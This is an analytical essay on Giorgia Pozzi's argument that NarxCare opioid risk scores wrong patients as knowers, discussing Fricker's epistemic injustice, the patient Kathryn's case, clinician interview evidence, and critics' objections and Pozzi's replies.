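# Giorgia Pozzi on opioid risk scores and machine learning-induced epistemic injustice

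## What are opioid risk scores, and what is epistemic injustice?

An opioid risk score is a number that software calculates from a patient's record of dispensed drugs to signal opioid-related danger. Opioids are a family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. In much of the United States, doctors and pharmacists can see these scores when they decide whether to prescribe or dispense a controlled drug. The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi (2023) argued in *Automated opioid risk scores* that the scores can do patients an epistemic injustice. The term comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker and means a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower.

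Pozzi's main example is a young woman called Kathryn, whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* in 2021. Kathryn has endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. It causes her severe abdominal pain, which oral opioids mostly kept under control. She once went to hospital because of the pain, and staff gave her opioids but discharged her a couple of days later without explanation, while her condition was still precarious. Her gynecologist then dropped her as a patient because of a very high risk score that Kathryn did not know she had. She later worked out that the likely cause was strong medicines for her sick pets, which had apparently ended up on her own record. By Pozzi's account, she found no way to clear the record and kept looking, without success, for a physician who would prescribe what she needed.

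### From prescription database to risk score

Kathryn's score drew on a prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP (Pozzi sometimes writes "Prediction" for "Prescription"). A PDMP is a state database of the opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other legally restricted drugs that pharmacies dispense. Electronic PDMPs date from the 1990s and were meant to reduce misuse, addiction and overdose by tracking prescriptions. At that stage, clinicians had to interpret the records themselves.

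Over the past decade or so, vendors have added software that does part of the interpreting. Jennifer Oliva's law review article *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), on which Pozzi relies heavily, describes platforms that gather sensitive data from a growing number of sources. Trade-secret algorithms then turn the data into an estimate of the patient's risk of misuse, overdose or diversion (passing the drugs on to someone else). Oliva and the vendor disagree about which data the algorithms use.

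The dominant platform is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss. Estimates of its reach vary. In May 2023, Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* reported that NarxCare was used in over half of the states, while Bamboo Health's current web page, *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, gives "more than 20" states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers. According to the same page, more than 40 states and territories pay Bamboo Health to run their PDMP, but not all of them use NarxCare. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare and Patients* says that in certain clinical situations the law requires prescribers to check the underlying PDMP record before they prescribe certain types of drug.

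A clinician who opens a patient's report sees a page of panels, which each state's administrators can configure. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes the usual panels. The patient's name, date of birth and address stay at the top, with the scores below them. Under the scores, a graph shows each prescription as a colored bar (red for opioids, blue for sedatives, green for stimulants), with the newest on the left and one pixel for every day of supply. Tables list the prescriptions, the prescribers and the pharmacies.

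Pozzi writes of "the risk score", but there are four scores. Three of them, the Narx Scores, cover narcotics (here, opioids), sedatives and stimulants, and each runs from 000 to 999. The first two digits show how the patient's exposure compares with that of everyone else in the state's database, based on doses, prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions. The last digit counts active prescriptions of that type, so a Narcotic score of 504 means the patient has four active opioid prescriptions. The company took its distribution of scores from one state, where about 78 percent of patients scored 200 or less and roughly 1 percent scored 600 or more.

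A patient who takes only sedatives will get a Narcotic score above zero even if no pharmacy has ever dispensed an opioid to them. Bamboo Health calls this an "awareness value" and includes it to remind clinicians that taking opioids and sedatives together is dangerous. A doctor who doesn't know this could easily mistake the score for a sign of past opioid use.

The fourth number, the Overdose Risk Score, also runs from 000 to 999 and summarizes the record. According to Bamboo Health, about 90 percent of patients fall between 000 and 399, and its fact sheet *Understanding NarxCare* (2023) adds that the display gives "Key Contributing Factors" for the score. Descriptions of what the score means have changed. In a product sheet, Appriss Health (2019) advertised "Predictive Risk Scores" for outcomes that included overdose and addiction, and said of the Narx Scores that higher numbers equated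 to "higher risk and misuse". The 2023 overview calls the Overdose Risk Score an indicator of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death. According to the current FAQ, the score does not predict overdose but compares the patient's record with the records of people who died. Pozzi treats the score as a measure of the likelihood of opioid misuse, which is closer to the 2019 description than to the current one.

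Bamboo Health cautions in every version of its material that NarxCare is "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision-making", and that nothing on the screen should be the sole justification for giving or refusing a drug. It illustrates the intended use with a 36-year-old man who has mild chronic back pain, a Narcotic score of 671 and 17 different prescribers in the past year. That pattern might look like "doctor shopping", or visiting many doctors to collect drugs. But the company points out in its overview that the man may simply attend a clinic with changing staff, or may depend on urgent care because he cannot get a regular appointment. The clinician should find out what explains the score.

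The timing of the score makes this harder. Many hospital systems place the Narx Scores in the patient's header or next to the vital signs, and Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to view them early in the visit, so a doctor may well have seen the number before the patient says anything about the pain. Patients cannot open NarxCare, though they can ask the state for the PDMP data behind it. A physician who thinks a score is wrong cannot correct it. The company refers such complaints to the state's PDMP, which can amend errors in the underlying records.

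Kathryn is not the only patient who learned of a score late. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a patient named Amirault, whom clinicians had previously refused medication without mentioning a Narx Score. Amirault found others in the same position in a Facebook group for chronic pain, and came to believe that the ratings had counted against her because she had had several operations and several doctors. The article presents this as her own inference. It also links database tracking to a fall in opioid prescriptions, but reports mixed evidence on whether tracking has helped curb the epidemic.

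### Being wronged as a knower

Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes a harm that can occur even where nothing else goes wrong. It is separate from the pain, lost treatment or lost trust in medicine that a patient may suffer when a doctor turns them away. People depend on one another for most of what they know. To take part in that exchange, a person has to be believed when they deserve it and be able to make themselves understood. The book distinguishes two ways someone can unfairly lose one or the other.

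Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2008) gives the example of a jury that disbelieves someone because of the color of his skin. In medicine, a doctor might discount a woman's report of severe pain because of the stereotype that women exaggerate pain, a stereotype Pozzi connects with lasting disparities in pain treatment. The doctor misses something true and useful, and wrongs the woman as a giver of knowledge.

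According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, in the central cases of testimonial injustice the hearer relies on a disparaging stereotype about a social group and holds on to it against the evidence because of an ethically bad feeling toward that group. An honest mistake about someone's credibility, such as a doctor doubting a patient after misreading a chart, may be serious but is not testimonial injustice in this sense.

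Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone has judged whether to believe the speaker. People make sense of their lives with shared words and concepts, which Fricker calls hermeneutical (interpretive) resources. Some groups have had little say in developing these resources because they were largely absent from the professions and institutions that shape public meanings. Fricker calls this exclusion hermeneutical marginalization. As a result, the shared concepts may fit the experience of the powerful quite well but fit the experience of the excluded group badly or not at all.

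In the simplest case, the concept does not exist. Before medicine recognized postpartum depression, a woman who became severely depressed after giving birth had no name for her condition, and neither did her husband, friends or doctor. Because these women did not feel as mothers were expected to, they seemed to be failing, and many were ashamed of what was in fact an illness. Pozzi traces the gap to the marginal place of women in biomedical research. Fricker's other well-known example is sexual harassment. Women who were harassed at work had trouble explaining what was wrong, even to themselves, until women in the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement compared their experiences and arrived at the concept.

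In other cases a familiar concept exists but misdescribes the person others apply it to. Fricker's example is Edmund White's autobiographical novel *A Boy's Own Story*, whose narrator grows up in 1950s America. People had words for homosexuality then, but the accepted meanings made it perverse or shameful. The boy has to understand his desires through a definition that people like him had no part in writing and that does not match what he feels. This second form matters more for opioid scores because everyone already has the word "addiction". Pozzi objects to what happens to the word's meaning when a score stands in for it.

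At least in principle, the hearer whose prejudice lowered the speaker's credibility is to blame for testimonial injustice. Fricker holds that no one is to blame for hermeneutical injustice, which she calls "purely structural". The fault lies in the concepts that everyone shares and no single person made. Before postpartum depression had a name, even the most patient and sympathetic doctor would have failed to understand a woman who had it, because the doctor lacked the concept too.

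According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker considers such a gap an injustice, and not just bad luck, because it harms some people and not others. She compares it to a welfare state that provides free healthcare but no dental care. Every citizen lacks dental coverage, but this harms only those who cannot afford a dentist. Similarly, in a society without the concept of sexual harassment, neither harasser nor victim can name what is going on, but only the victim is worse off for it. The gap can even benefit the harasser, whose conduct goes unchallenged.

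Hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator in the sense that no individual inflicts the failure of understanding on a particular speaker. Individuals can still contribute to the marginalization behind a gap in shared concepts, and the encyclopedia mentions ageism among employers as an example. A good listener can prevent testimonial injustice altogether by correcting for prejudice, but can only soften hermeneutical injustice, because the damage was done before the conversation. The listener does this by noticing that the speaker is struggling with poor shared concepts and by giving more credit to what sounds confused. Fricker treats this kind of listening as a virtue, which she calls hermeneutical justice.

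### Why patients were already vulnerable

Fricker's cases mostly involve race, sex and sexuality. Ian James Kidd and Havi Carel extended the theory to illness in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016), well before Pozzi applied it to scoring software. They argued that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to both kinds of injustice, partly because of stereotypes (the patient as "the moaner" or "the drama queen", too anxious to think straight) and partly because short consultations, shift work and standard protocols in hospitals and clinics leave little room for what a patient has to say. They cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average, and only 17 patients finished their opening statement. The study is old and does not prove prejudice, since interruption alone can't show that, but it gives some idea of how little of a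 patient's account a doctor may hear.

On hermeneutical injustice, Kidd and Carel think that most ill people have the concepts they need to describe their experience well enough in ordinary language. But these descriptions are hard to quantify and tend to be treated as private or "subjective", so they have little influence on clinical decisions. Kidd and Carel also describe epistemic isolation, in which a person cannot get information that exists elsewhere, as when a regime blocks websites. They thought ill people were less prone to this. Kathryn's situation is fairly close to it, because other people could see her score and she did not know it existed.

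Kidd and Carel say plainly that patients are not always right about their own condition, and that some illnesses impair judgment. They object to the habit of assuming in advance that patients are less credible.

Pozzi, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, received a doctorate there in April 2024 with a dissertation on the same subject, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*. In the 2023 paper, Pozzi argues that a scoring system can itself cause hermeneutical injustice, beyond any prejudice in the people who use it. According to Pozzi, NarxCare in practice determines what it means to be at high risk of opioid misuse, in a way that neither patients nor physicians can inspect or change, so a patient such as Kathryn can neither make sense of her treatment nor effectively dispute it. Physicians could once have made up for some of this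 by listening well, but Pozzi argues that they now depend on the score themselves.

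## How does Pozzi argue that the scores wrong patients as knowers?

Pozzi builds the argument around a patient like Kathryn, whose score wrongly marks her as high-risk. It therefore doesn't cover patients whose high scores are accurate. Pozzi sets three conditions for a hermeneutical injustice and argues that the opioid scores meet all of them:

1. The system has an unwarranted epistemic privilege. It can fix meanings and shape the concepts people share (the privilege), and humans cannot intervene (which makes it unwarranted).
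2. This privilege hinders understanding and communication between doctors and patients, so that they cannot make sense of important parts of what is going on.
3. The combination leaves people considerably worse off, especially those who already had little say in the shared concepts.

Pozzi adapted the conditions from a 2015 paper by Wardrope on medicalization and separates them only for the sake of analysis.

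### Who decides what a red flag means?

Doctors have epistemic privilege too, and Pozzi often does not object to it. When a physician interprets a CT scan, the patient mostly has to accept the interpretation. Pozzi considers this warranted because training, experience and the scientific literature make the physician a reliable interpreter.

Rigid protocols are a harder case. If a form only has room for what staff can count, a patient's description of her pain may have no effect on the decision, however accurate it is. Pozzi thinks a protocol can gain unwarranted privilege this way, but adds in a footnote that much depends on the staff. A doctor who takes the time to listen can make up for what the form leaves out.

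The problem with opioid scores begins with the concept of addiction. Medicine defines addiction by criteria that a clinician can check. But developers of a scoring system must choose which facts to use as proxies for risk, how much each fact counts, and where to draw the line between worrying and harmless cases. These choices involve values, and doctors and patients can't see them. The people flagged by the score may therefore be quite different from those who meet the medical definition, while everyone in the clinic treats the two groups as the same.

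Pozzi also objects to how people judge the systems' success. Following Oliva, Pozzi writes that the systems count as efficient if doctors issue fewer opioid prescriptions. By that measure, taking Kathryn's opioids away was a success. The measure leaves out whether the patients who lost their prescriptions were ever at risk, and whether their pain, mental health or quality of life got better or worse.

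Finally, information flows only from the system to doctors, who cannot revise a score even when they learn something that would overturn it. The state can correct wrong entries, but this doesn't help when an accurate record is misleading, as when a patient has a long list of prescribers because of a complicated illness.

Pozzi uses two tests for whether a privilege is unwarranted. Under the formal condition, it is unwarranted if humans cannot intervene, while in the CT example it depends on whether the interpreter is reliable. A doctor cannot edit the result of a blood test, but few people would call that an injustice, because the test is good and the doctor can repeat it. Pozzi's summary of the condition includes both "questionable proxies" and the lack of any way to contest the result. The condition is plausible only with both, so the argument depends partly on how well the scores work.

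The claim about meaning also has a gap. A faulty pregnancy test gives wrong answers without changing what "pregnant" means, and a doctor who wrongly concludes from a score that Kathryn is addicted may be applying the ordinary medical concept to the wrong person. The meaning would shift only if clinicians used the score as their working definition of addiction and no longer asked whether a flagged patient meets the medical criteria.

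Something like this may have happened to Kathryn. In the part of the *Wired* story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a staff member told her on her fourth day in hospital that she would get no more opioids. The staff member mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart" and said that, given her prescriptions, Kathryn obviously needed help "that is not pain-related". The scores and prescriptions seem to have taken the place of a diagnosis. But this is one remark by one person, and Pozzi gives no evidence about how clinicians in general now use the word "addiction". The passage also means that Pozzi is not quite right to say that Kathryn went home without any explanation, because she got a curt one that she had no way to check.

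### What did clinicians say in interviews?

The condition about understanding rests on epistemic opacity. Following Durán and Formanek, Pozzi uses this term for cases where a person cannot access every relevant step that justifies a result, and could not check them all even with access. Pozzi blames both the complexity of machine learning and the company's unwillingness to explain its product. Disclosure would end the secrecy but not the complexity. But Pozzi grants that simple methods such as linear regression are usually interpretable, so if NarxCare uses such a method, secrecy may be the whole problem. Either way, if neither the doctor nor the patient can see what raised a score, neither can show that it was something harmless.

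Pozzi's evidence about communication comes mainly from two quotations in interview studies by Hildebran and colleagues (2014 and 2016). One clinician described "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the PDMP secret from patients as far as possible. Another would leave the room to get the PDMP report and, if the patient seemed to be lying, come back and refuse the prescription. The first style, called avoidance, prevents patients from correcting mistakes because they never hear of them. Under the second, called confrontation, patients can reply, but their doctor already believes the report. Pozzi suspects that such habits push medicine back toward paternalism.

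The studies give a more mixed picture. For the 2014 study, researchers held two online focus groups and seven telephone interviews with 35 clinicians from nine states, in fields ranging from pain management and emergency medicine to dentistry. Some, mainly in pain clinics, routinely looked up all their patients. Others did so only when the patient or the opioid prescription was new, or when they already suspected abuse. Besides avoidance and confrontation, participants described talking openly with patients about possible addiction or safety concerns, which Pozzi does not mention. A qualitative study of this size cannot show how common each style is, but it does show that clinicians can use a PDMP and still talk openly with patients.

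The 2016 study and Leichtling and colleagues' *Clinicians' Use of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in Clinical Practice and Decision-Making* (2016) both used interviews with clinicians in Oregon. Leichtling and colleagues found that clinicians declined to prescribe to new patients with worrisome profiles.

A bigger problem for Pozzi is that these clinicians were probably not looking at scores. The quoted remarks are about PDMP reports and don't mention a score. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Prescription drug monitoring programs* (2018), the standard profile was a spreadsheet-like list of prescriptions that prescribers had to assess for themselves. Only about half of the states had developed enhanced profiles with summary information by May 2017, after all these interviews had taken place. Oregon is unlikely to have been an early adopter. Tornay (2023), in *Despite Oregon's high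 opioid abuse rates*, reported that the state was one of the last to set up a PDMP and had since lagged behind others in what data it captured and how it used them. A few participants in the 2014 study may have seen an early score, but they must mostly have been describing people reading lists. Pozzi also cites a 2021 review by Picco and colleagues as evidence that doctors are refusing or dismissing more patients, but that review is about PDMPs in general.

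So the interviews are weak evidence about machine learning. If clinicians were already hiding the report or using it to accuse patients when it was just a list, an algorithm cannot be the original cause, though it might make things worse. A doctor can ask about one entry on a list, and Kathryn could answer that the drug was for a sick pet, which isn't possible with a three-digit number. But NarxCare shows the list on the same page as the scores, so a doctor can still ask.

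Settling this requires research on NarxCare itself, which has been slow to appear. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026) is an ethnographic study of NarxCare that includes interviews with clinicians. More than three years after Pozzi's paper, it started from the premise that little was known about how such tools shape clinical encounters.

### Who is worse off?

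Pozzi sorts the disadvantage into epistemic, moral and practical harm. The epistemic harm is that what patients know about themselves neither goes into the score nor counts as evidence against it. The practical harm is that Kathryn lost treatment and suffered pain that doctors could have relieved.

Pozzi identifies the moral harm as stigma and discrimination, relying on Oliva's account of what goes into the scores. One alleged input is a history of sexual trauma. Women are more likely than men to report sexual abuse and to seek psychological support, so Pozzi infers that they will "by default" have higher scores. People with serious illnesses can appear to be doctor shopping because they see several specialists, and people in rural areas because they travel a long way to a pharmacy. *Dosing Discrimination* adds poor and uninsured patients, and patients with disabilities or mental health conditions,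 to the groups at risk.

Oliva words this claim more carefully than Pozzi, writing that the proxies "likely" inflate these groups' scores. Pozzi does not compare women's and men's actual scores, and Bamboo Health disputes Oliva's account of the inputs, so this part of the argument is a prediction based on how the system supposedly works.

Kathryn was at least lucky enough to find out why her score was high. Pozzi notes that patients who are sicker or less comfortable with technology may not find out.

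Pozzi also says that Kathryn was "hermeneutically marginalized" when the hospital sent her home. This stretches Fricker's term, which refers to the lasting exclusion of a whole group, not to one bad discharge. Chronic pain patients as a group probably had no part in deciding what would count as risk, and saying so would be closer to Fricker's meaning.

### What does "automated hermeneutical appropriation" add?

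Pozzi calls the process as a whole "automated hermeneutical appropriation." It occurs when a machine learning system establishes meanings and shared concepts without human oversight, which impairs understanding and communication among the people involved in a medical decision. Another sign of it is that physicians have very little power to protect patients from the injustice.

Pozzi uses "appropriation" to mean that software takes over the task of settling what "high risk" means, which should have stayed with people. The term has a different meaning in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, where Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) describe epistemic appropriation as powerful people taking over ideas from a marginalized community without crediting the people who had them. Pozzi takes no position on whether software can be an agent, so her use of the term doesn't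 imply that NarxCare wants anything.

The conditions already contain much of the idea. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, summarize it as the algorithm establishing meanings for concepts such as "addiction" without human intervention, which adds little to the condition about privilege. The term also brings in the physician. Pozzi borrows a test from the philosopher Byskov, who holds that people can suffer this kind of injustice only if they are affected by decisions they cannot influence. Doctors formally have the final say on a prescription, but Pozzi argues that they cannot decide independently of the score and are likely to be blamed if the decision goes badly. They are therefore victims too, though to a much lesser degree than patients. Because doctors cannot decide independently, Fricker's remedy of a doctor who listens well is no longer enough.

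### Is it really hermeneutical injustice?

By the time Kathryn was looking for a new doctor, she knew that she had endometriosis, that a score had counted against her, and why the score was probably high. She could explain all this in ordinary words that any doctor would understand, but nobody acted on it. Her case fits awkwardly with Pozzi's summary of hermeneutical injustice, in which someone cannot properly comprehend her own experience and so cannot make it intelligible to others.

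For a time, Kathryn did not understand what was happening because she lacked information about her chart. If a laboratory mixes up a patient's blood sample, that patient lacks information too, but we wouldn't say that society is missing a concept. Amirault, the other patient who learned of a score late, is arguably a better example. She came to suspect the ratings after finding other pain patients in the same position, which looks a bit like how women arrived at the concept of sexual harassment.

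Pozzi's best answer relies on Fricker's second form of hermeneutical injustice, where a concept exists but misdescribes the person, as with the narrator of Edmund White's *A Boy's Own Story*. Kathryn's society has the concept of addiction, and on Pozzi's account the score imposed a version of it that did not fit her. Pozzi follows Mason (2021) in treating such cases as failures to apply an available concept to one's own experience, and admits that Fricker does not say this explicitly. On this view, it matters little that Kathryn knew the label was wrong. White's narrator could have known the same about his label and would still have had to live among people who believed it.

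The comparison is imperfect. The narrator's society had no decent concept of homosexuality, so most people he confided in would have understood him through the bad one. Kathryn's doctors, however, already had adequate concepts of addiction and chronic pain. Pozzi's answer works only if the score displaced these concepts so thoroughly that the doctors could not recognize "those drugs were for my pets" as a reason to doubt the score. Otherwise, they understood her and either did not believe her or were afraid to act.

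If Kathryn's doctors did not believe her, testimonial injustice seems to fit the case better. Pozzi argues in a companion paper that it is also present. Quaresmini and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by treating each as a gap between an ideal and what a person actually gets, in credibility for testimonial injustice and in access to shared concepts for hermeneutical injustice. Kathryn was a reliable source on her own pets but was given little credibility, and it is hard to name a shared concept that she couldn't use. Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice also requires prejudice about social identity, and a doctor who trusts a number too much may have none. But the stereotype of the addict who lies to get drugs would qualify, and a high score makes it easy to apply.

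Another candidate is contributory injustice, a term from the philosopher Dotson. It occurs when people have good ways of understanding their own experience, but others choose to ignore these and keep relying on prejudiced ones. Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, gives the example of long COVID. Patients with lasting symptoms understood what was happening to them before many of their doctors did. They found that their doctors' medical framework had no place for these symptoms, so they cataloged the symptoms themselves and wrote a report defining the condition.

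Hardalupas does not analyze opioid scores and mentions Pozzi only as one of several authors who apply Fricker's two kinds of injustice to medical AI. But Pozzi's complaint that doctors keep ignoring what Kathryn knows sounds more like contributory injustice than hermeneutical injustice. The fit is imperfect, because a doctor who fears losing a license, or who cannot tell why a score is high, has less choice than one who dismisses a patient's report. Kathryn was also offering a fact about her pets and an idea of addiction that medicine already accepts, rather than a new concept developed by pain patients.

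Hardalupas's own concept, epistemic calcification, may be more useful here. Once institutions build a way of understanding the world into their routines, it tends to stop adapting but remain dominant. One of Hardalupas's examples is an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Because providers spend less on Black patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

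Obermeyer and colleagues also found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent. Hardalupas doesn't think that is enough, because patients would still have no way to contribute their understanding of what they need. The same is true of software that diagnoses autism. Its developers draw on research that portrays autistic people as lacking self-understanding, and building this portrayal into a diagnostic tool will make it even harder for autistic people to challenge.

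Correcting the records behind opioid scores would not put things right for every patient. If the state had removed the pets' medicines from Kathryn's record and her score had fallen, her gynecologist might have kept her as a patient. But a woman who really did get several drugs from several doctors for her endometriosis would still have a high score, and the state would have no error to correct. By Hardalupas's reasoning, she would need a way to challenge the assumption that a record like hers is a sign of danger.

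## What does the system add to human prejudice?

Pozzi thinks NarxCare adds to the prejudice that patients in pain already face. Doctors disbelieved these patients long before software scored them, so a critic could say that the system only gives doctors a new excuse. Pozzi's reason for disagreeing is that a patient who meets a prejudiced doctor can look for a fairer one, but if the patient has a high score, the fairer doctor sees it too and has their own reasons to go along with it.

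### Are physicians victims too?

Pozzi counts doctors among the victims because they formally have the final say but cannot decide independently of the score. Prescribing against it is personally risky because doctors with a reputation for overprescribing can lose their license, and in some states the PDMP can automatically alert health or law enforcement agencies to suspicious prescribing.

Under Byskov's "stakeholder condition", this wrongs doctors as knowers only if they are both affected by the decision and excluded from influencing it. They are clearly affected, but their exclusion is less clear, since they sign the prescription. Pozzi answers that Kathryn's doctor made the final choice but had no real part in the reasoning behind it, because she had to act on a result she could not examine.

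Byskov lists five conditions for calling something an epistemic injustice, and Pozzi checks physicians against only this one. Pozzi's conclusion that doctors experience epistemic injustice "to a certain extent" is suitably modest. Pozzi also warns that doctors whose judgment counts for little may lose skills, disengage from their patients and avoid responsibility, but presents this as a possibility, not an observed effect.

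The doctors' position matters to patients because Fricker's remedy for hermeneutical injustice relies on a good listener. Pozzi objects that this remedy suits settings where people deal only with each other. In Kathryn's case, the listener also depends on the system, so nobody she can turn to has the authority to correct it.

This argument conflates disbelieving patients with failing to act on what they say. Suppose Kathryn tells a new doctor about her pets, and the doctor believes her but refuses the prescription for fear of an investigation. Kathryn still goes home in pain, even though the doctor gave her the credibility she deserves and so seems to have met Fricker's standard for listening. Pozzi also requires that patients' information be "acted on", which good listening alone cannot guarantee.

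### How does a score lower a patient's credibility?

The higher standard comes from a companion paper, *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in the same month. Pozzi argued there that doctors treat risk scores as markers of trustworthiness, which are signs a hearer uses to judge whether to believe a speaker. Everyone needs such signs, because we can't check most of what people tell us, but some of them are bad. Fricker's example is seventeenth-century England, where being a gentleman made a person's word more credible and women lost credibility because they were not gentlemen.

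How much a doctor needs these markers depends on the complaint. If a patient reports pain and the X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor hardly has to wonder whether to believe the patient. With chronic pain, a scan may show nothing, and the patient's word may be the main evidence. In these cases doctors are most tempted to rely on a score that looks objective, and the patient is already under suspicion of addiction. The Oregon interviews are consistent with this. Clinicians who turned away new patients with worrying PDMP profiles (probably lists, not scores) made an exception for acute conditions they could verify.

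A doctor with good reason to distrust a patient can do so without injustice, and Pozzi does not ask doctors to believe everything patients tell them. Pozzi therefore needs to show that a high risk score is not a good enough reason for distrust.

Part of the case is statistical. The system places a patient in a reference class, such as people who have seen a certain number of doctors, and relates that class to people who misuse opioids. Pozzi says it is illegitimate to move from the class to the individual "without further consideration". That qualification is essential because medicine applies population figures to individuals all the time. Doctors prescribe a patient statins largely because people with similar cholesterol and blood pressure often have heart attacks. The mistake is to rely on the class alone when better information about the person is available. If half of all patients with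 a certain score misuse opioids, one in two is a reasonable guess for a patient the doctor knows nothing else about. It is no longer reasonable once the patient explains that the drugs were for her pets and shows the vet's bills.

Pozzi does not bring out a simpler problem. Even a perfectly accurate score would measure a patient's risk, not whether she is honest. She can be in real danger of an overdose and still be telling the truth about her pain.

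Pozzi also argues that the scores lower the credibility of some groups more than others. If criminal history raises a score, for example, it will count against racial minorities, whom the police in the United States watch more closely. This would meet Fricker's requirement of a link to social identity, even if the doctor has no prejudice. The argument depends on Oliva's account of the scores' inputs, which is disputed.

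For the case of the unprejudiced doctor, Pozzi draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 2012 that testimonial exclusion becomes structural when institutions shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so". Pozzi thinks this describes a clinic where doctors routinely act on scores they can't change. The result is what Symons and Alvarado call a "contestability vacuum", in which a person with a wrong result has nowhere to complain. If a single doctor refuses a patient pain relief because she is a woman, an unbiased colleague may notice and correct it, but a colleague who opens Kathryn's chart sees the same score as the first doctor.

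### Is this different in kind from a biased doctor?

Two commentators in the same journal doubted that the software was the real problem. Gillett (2023), writing from the perspective of psychiatry in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, objected that Pozzi's argument risks idealizing medicine as it was before such tools. Pozzi quotes Gillett's statement that "traditional models of clinical practice in psychiatry are far from a utopia". On Pozzi's reading, Gillett also treats injustice that comes through a machine as essentially the same as injustice between people.

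Pozzi replied in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), which the dissertation reprints as an appendix. Pozzi agrees that ordinary practice is full of epistemic injustice and points out that the original paper cited studies of racial prejudice in pain care. But Pozzi sees two differences. First, a faulty scoring system spreads the same errors across many patients and makes them harder to notice and challenge. Second, to judge fairly whether a patient is telling the truth, a clinician needs evidence that does not come from the system and must be able to use it to justify a decision that contradicts the score. Pozzi says that current use of the scores does not seem to allow this.

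Scale is a difference of degree. It can matter enormously, but a prejudiced textbook also reaches thousands of patients.

The point about independent evidence looks more like a difference of kind, but Pozzi overstates it. Kathryn's doctor could examine her, read her history and ask about any odd entries in her prescription list. Pozzi's own later work shows how useful such evidence can be. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding, and an AI system that recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to wait and monitor, partly because the patient is stable and worried after bad experiences with these drugs. They argue that doctors should not have a fixed rule of deferring to the system, overruling it or asking a colleague, because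 either side may be wrong or both partly right, and the disagreement itself can be informative.

Kathryn's doctor could have had the same sort of evidence. But the doctor may have lacked the freedom to act on it, and that freedom depends on much more than the software.

The other objection came from Nguyen, who argued that Pozzi had passed too quickly over automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. If that is the core of the problem, the fairly ordinary remedy is to teach doctors what the scores can't do. Pozzi agrees that automation bias is important and that training can reduce it. But in the reply, reprinted in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi argues that even a physician who distrusts the score would find it extremely hard to go against it, because the law and surrounding institutions leave physicians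 so little discretion.

This is a good answer to Nguyen, but it creates a problem for the claim of testimonial injustice. Unlike automation bias, fear of losing a license affects what a doctor does rather than what the doctor believes. The critical physician in Pozzi's reply may believe the patient completely, in which case the patient loses no credibility and suffers no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Anderson's structural version can still cover the case, because the patient's testimony has no influence on the outcome whatever the doctor privately thinks. Pozzi therefore needs Anderson's version here, which has less to do with prejudice than the version the companion paper starts from.

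### How much of the work does the law do?

In the reply to Nguyen, Pozzi overstates the legal requirement by writing that physicians are "legally required to observe PDMP recommendations". The companion paper says only that 13 states require healthcare workers to consult PDMP records, and that physicians elsewhere check them when a case looks suspicious. Having to consult a record does not oblige a doctor to follow a score, and a NarxCare score does not specify what to prescribe. The pressure on doctors comes from what might happen afterwards.

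In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) use more careful wording than Pozzi's earlier work, describing physicians as "implicitly bound" to follow the system. They also come closer to Nguyen's view, writing that the case seems closer to automation bias than to algorithmic bias, except that legal incentives help cause the over-reliance. Liability normally encourages professionals to take responsibility for their decisions, but they argue that it does the opposite here, because a doctor who follows the score is "on the safe side". They cite Buonora and colleagues, clinicians who wrote about NarxCare in 2024 and worried that "fear of criminal liability" could conflict with their best judgment. This is evidence that some doctors feel the pressure, but it doesn't show how often the pressure changes a prescription.

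Most of the pressure on a physician who questions the score seems to come from the law and its enforcement rather than the algorithm. Without the legal threat, a doctor could see an unexplained score, listen to Kathryn and prescribe anyway. Doctors who still deferred to the score would be showing automation bias, as Nguyen says. If the threat remained but the score disappeared, a doctor would still see a long list of prescriptions and worry about the consequences of adding to it. Clinicians were already turning patients away when most PDMPs offered only lists. The automatic alerts are about the doctor's prescribing, so they could also work without patient scores.

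The algorithm makes this pressure harder to resist. A doctor who prescribes despite a worrying list can write down why each entry is harmless. When there is also a high score, the doctor can still explain the entries, but cannot show how far they account for the score if the company keeps the weights secret. An investigator might then ask why the doctor ignored a warning, and the doctor may not feel safe answering that they believed the patient.

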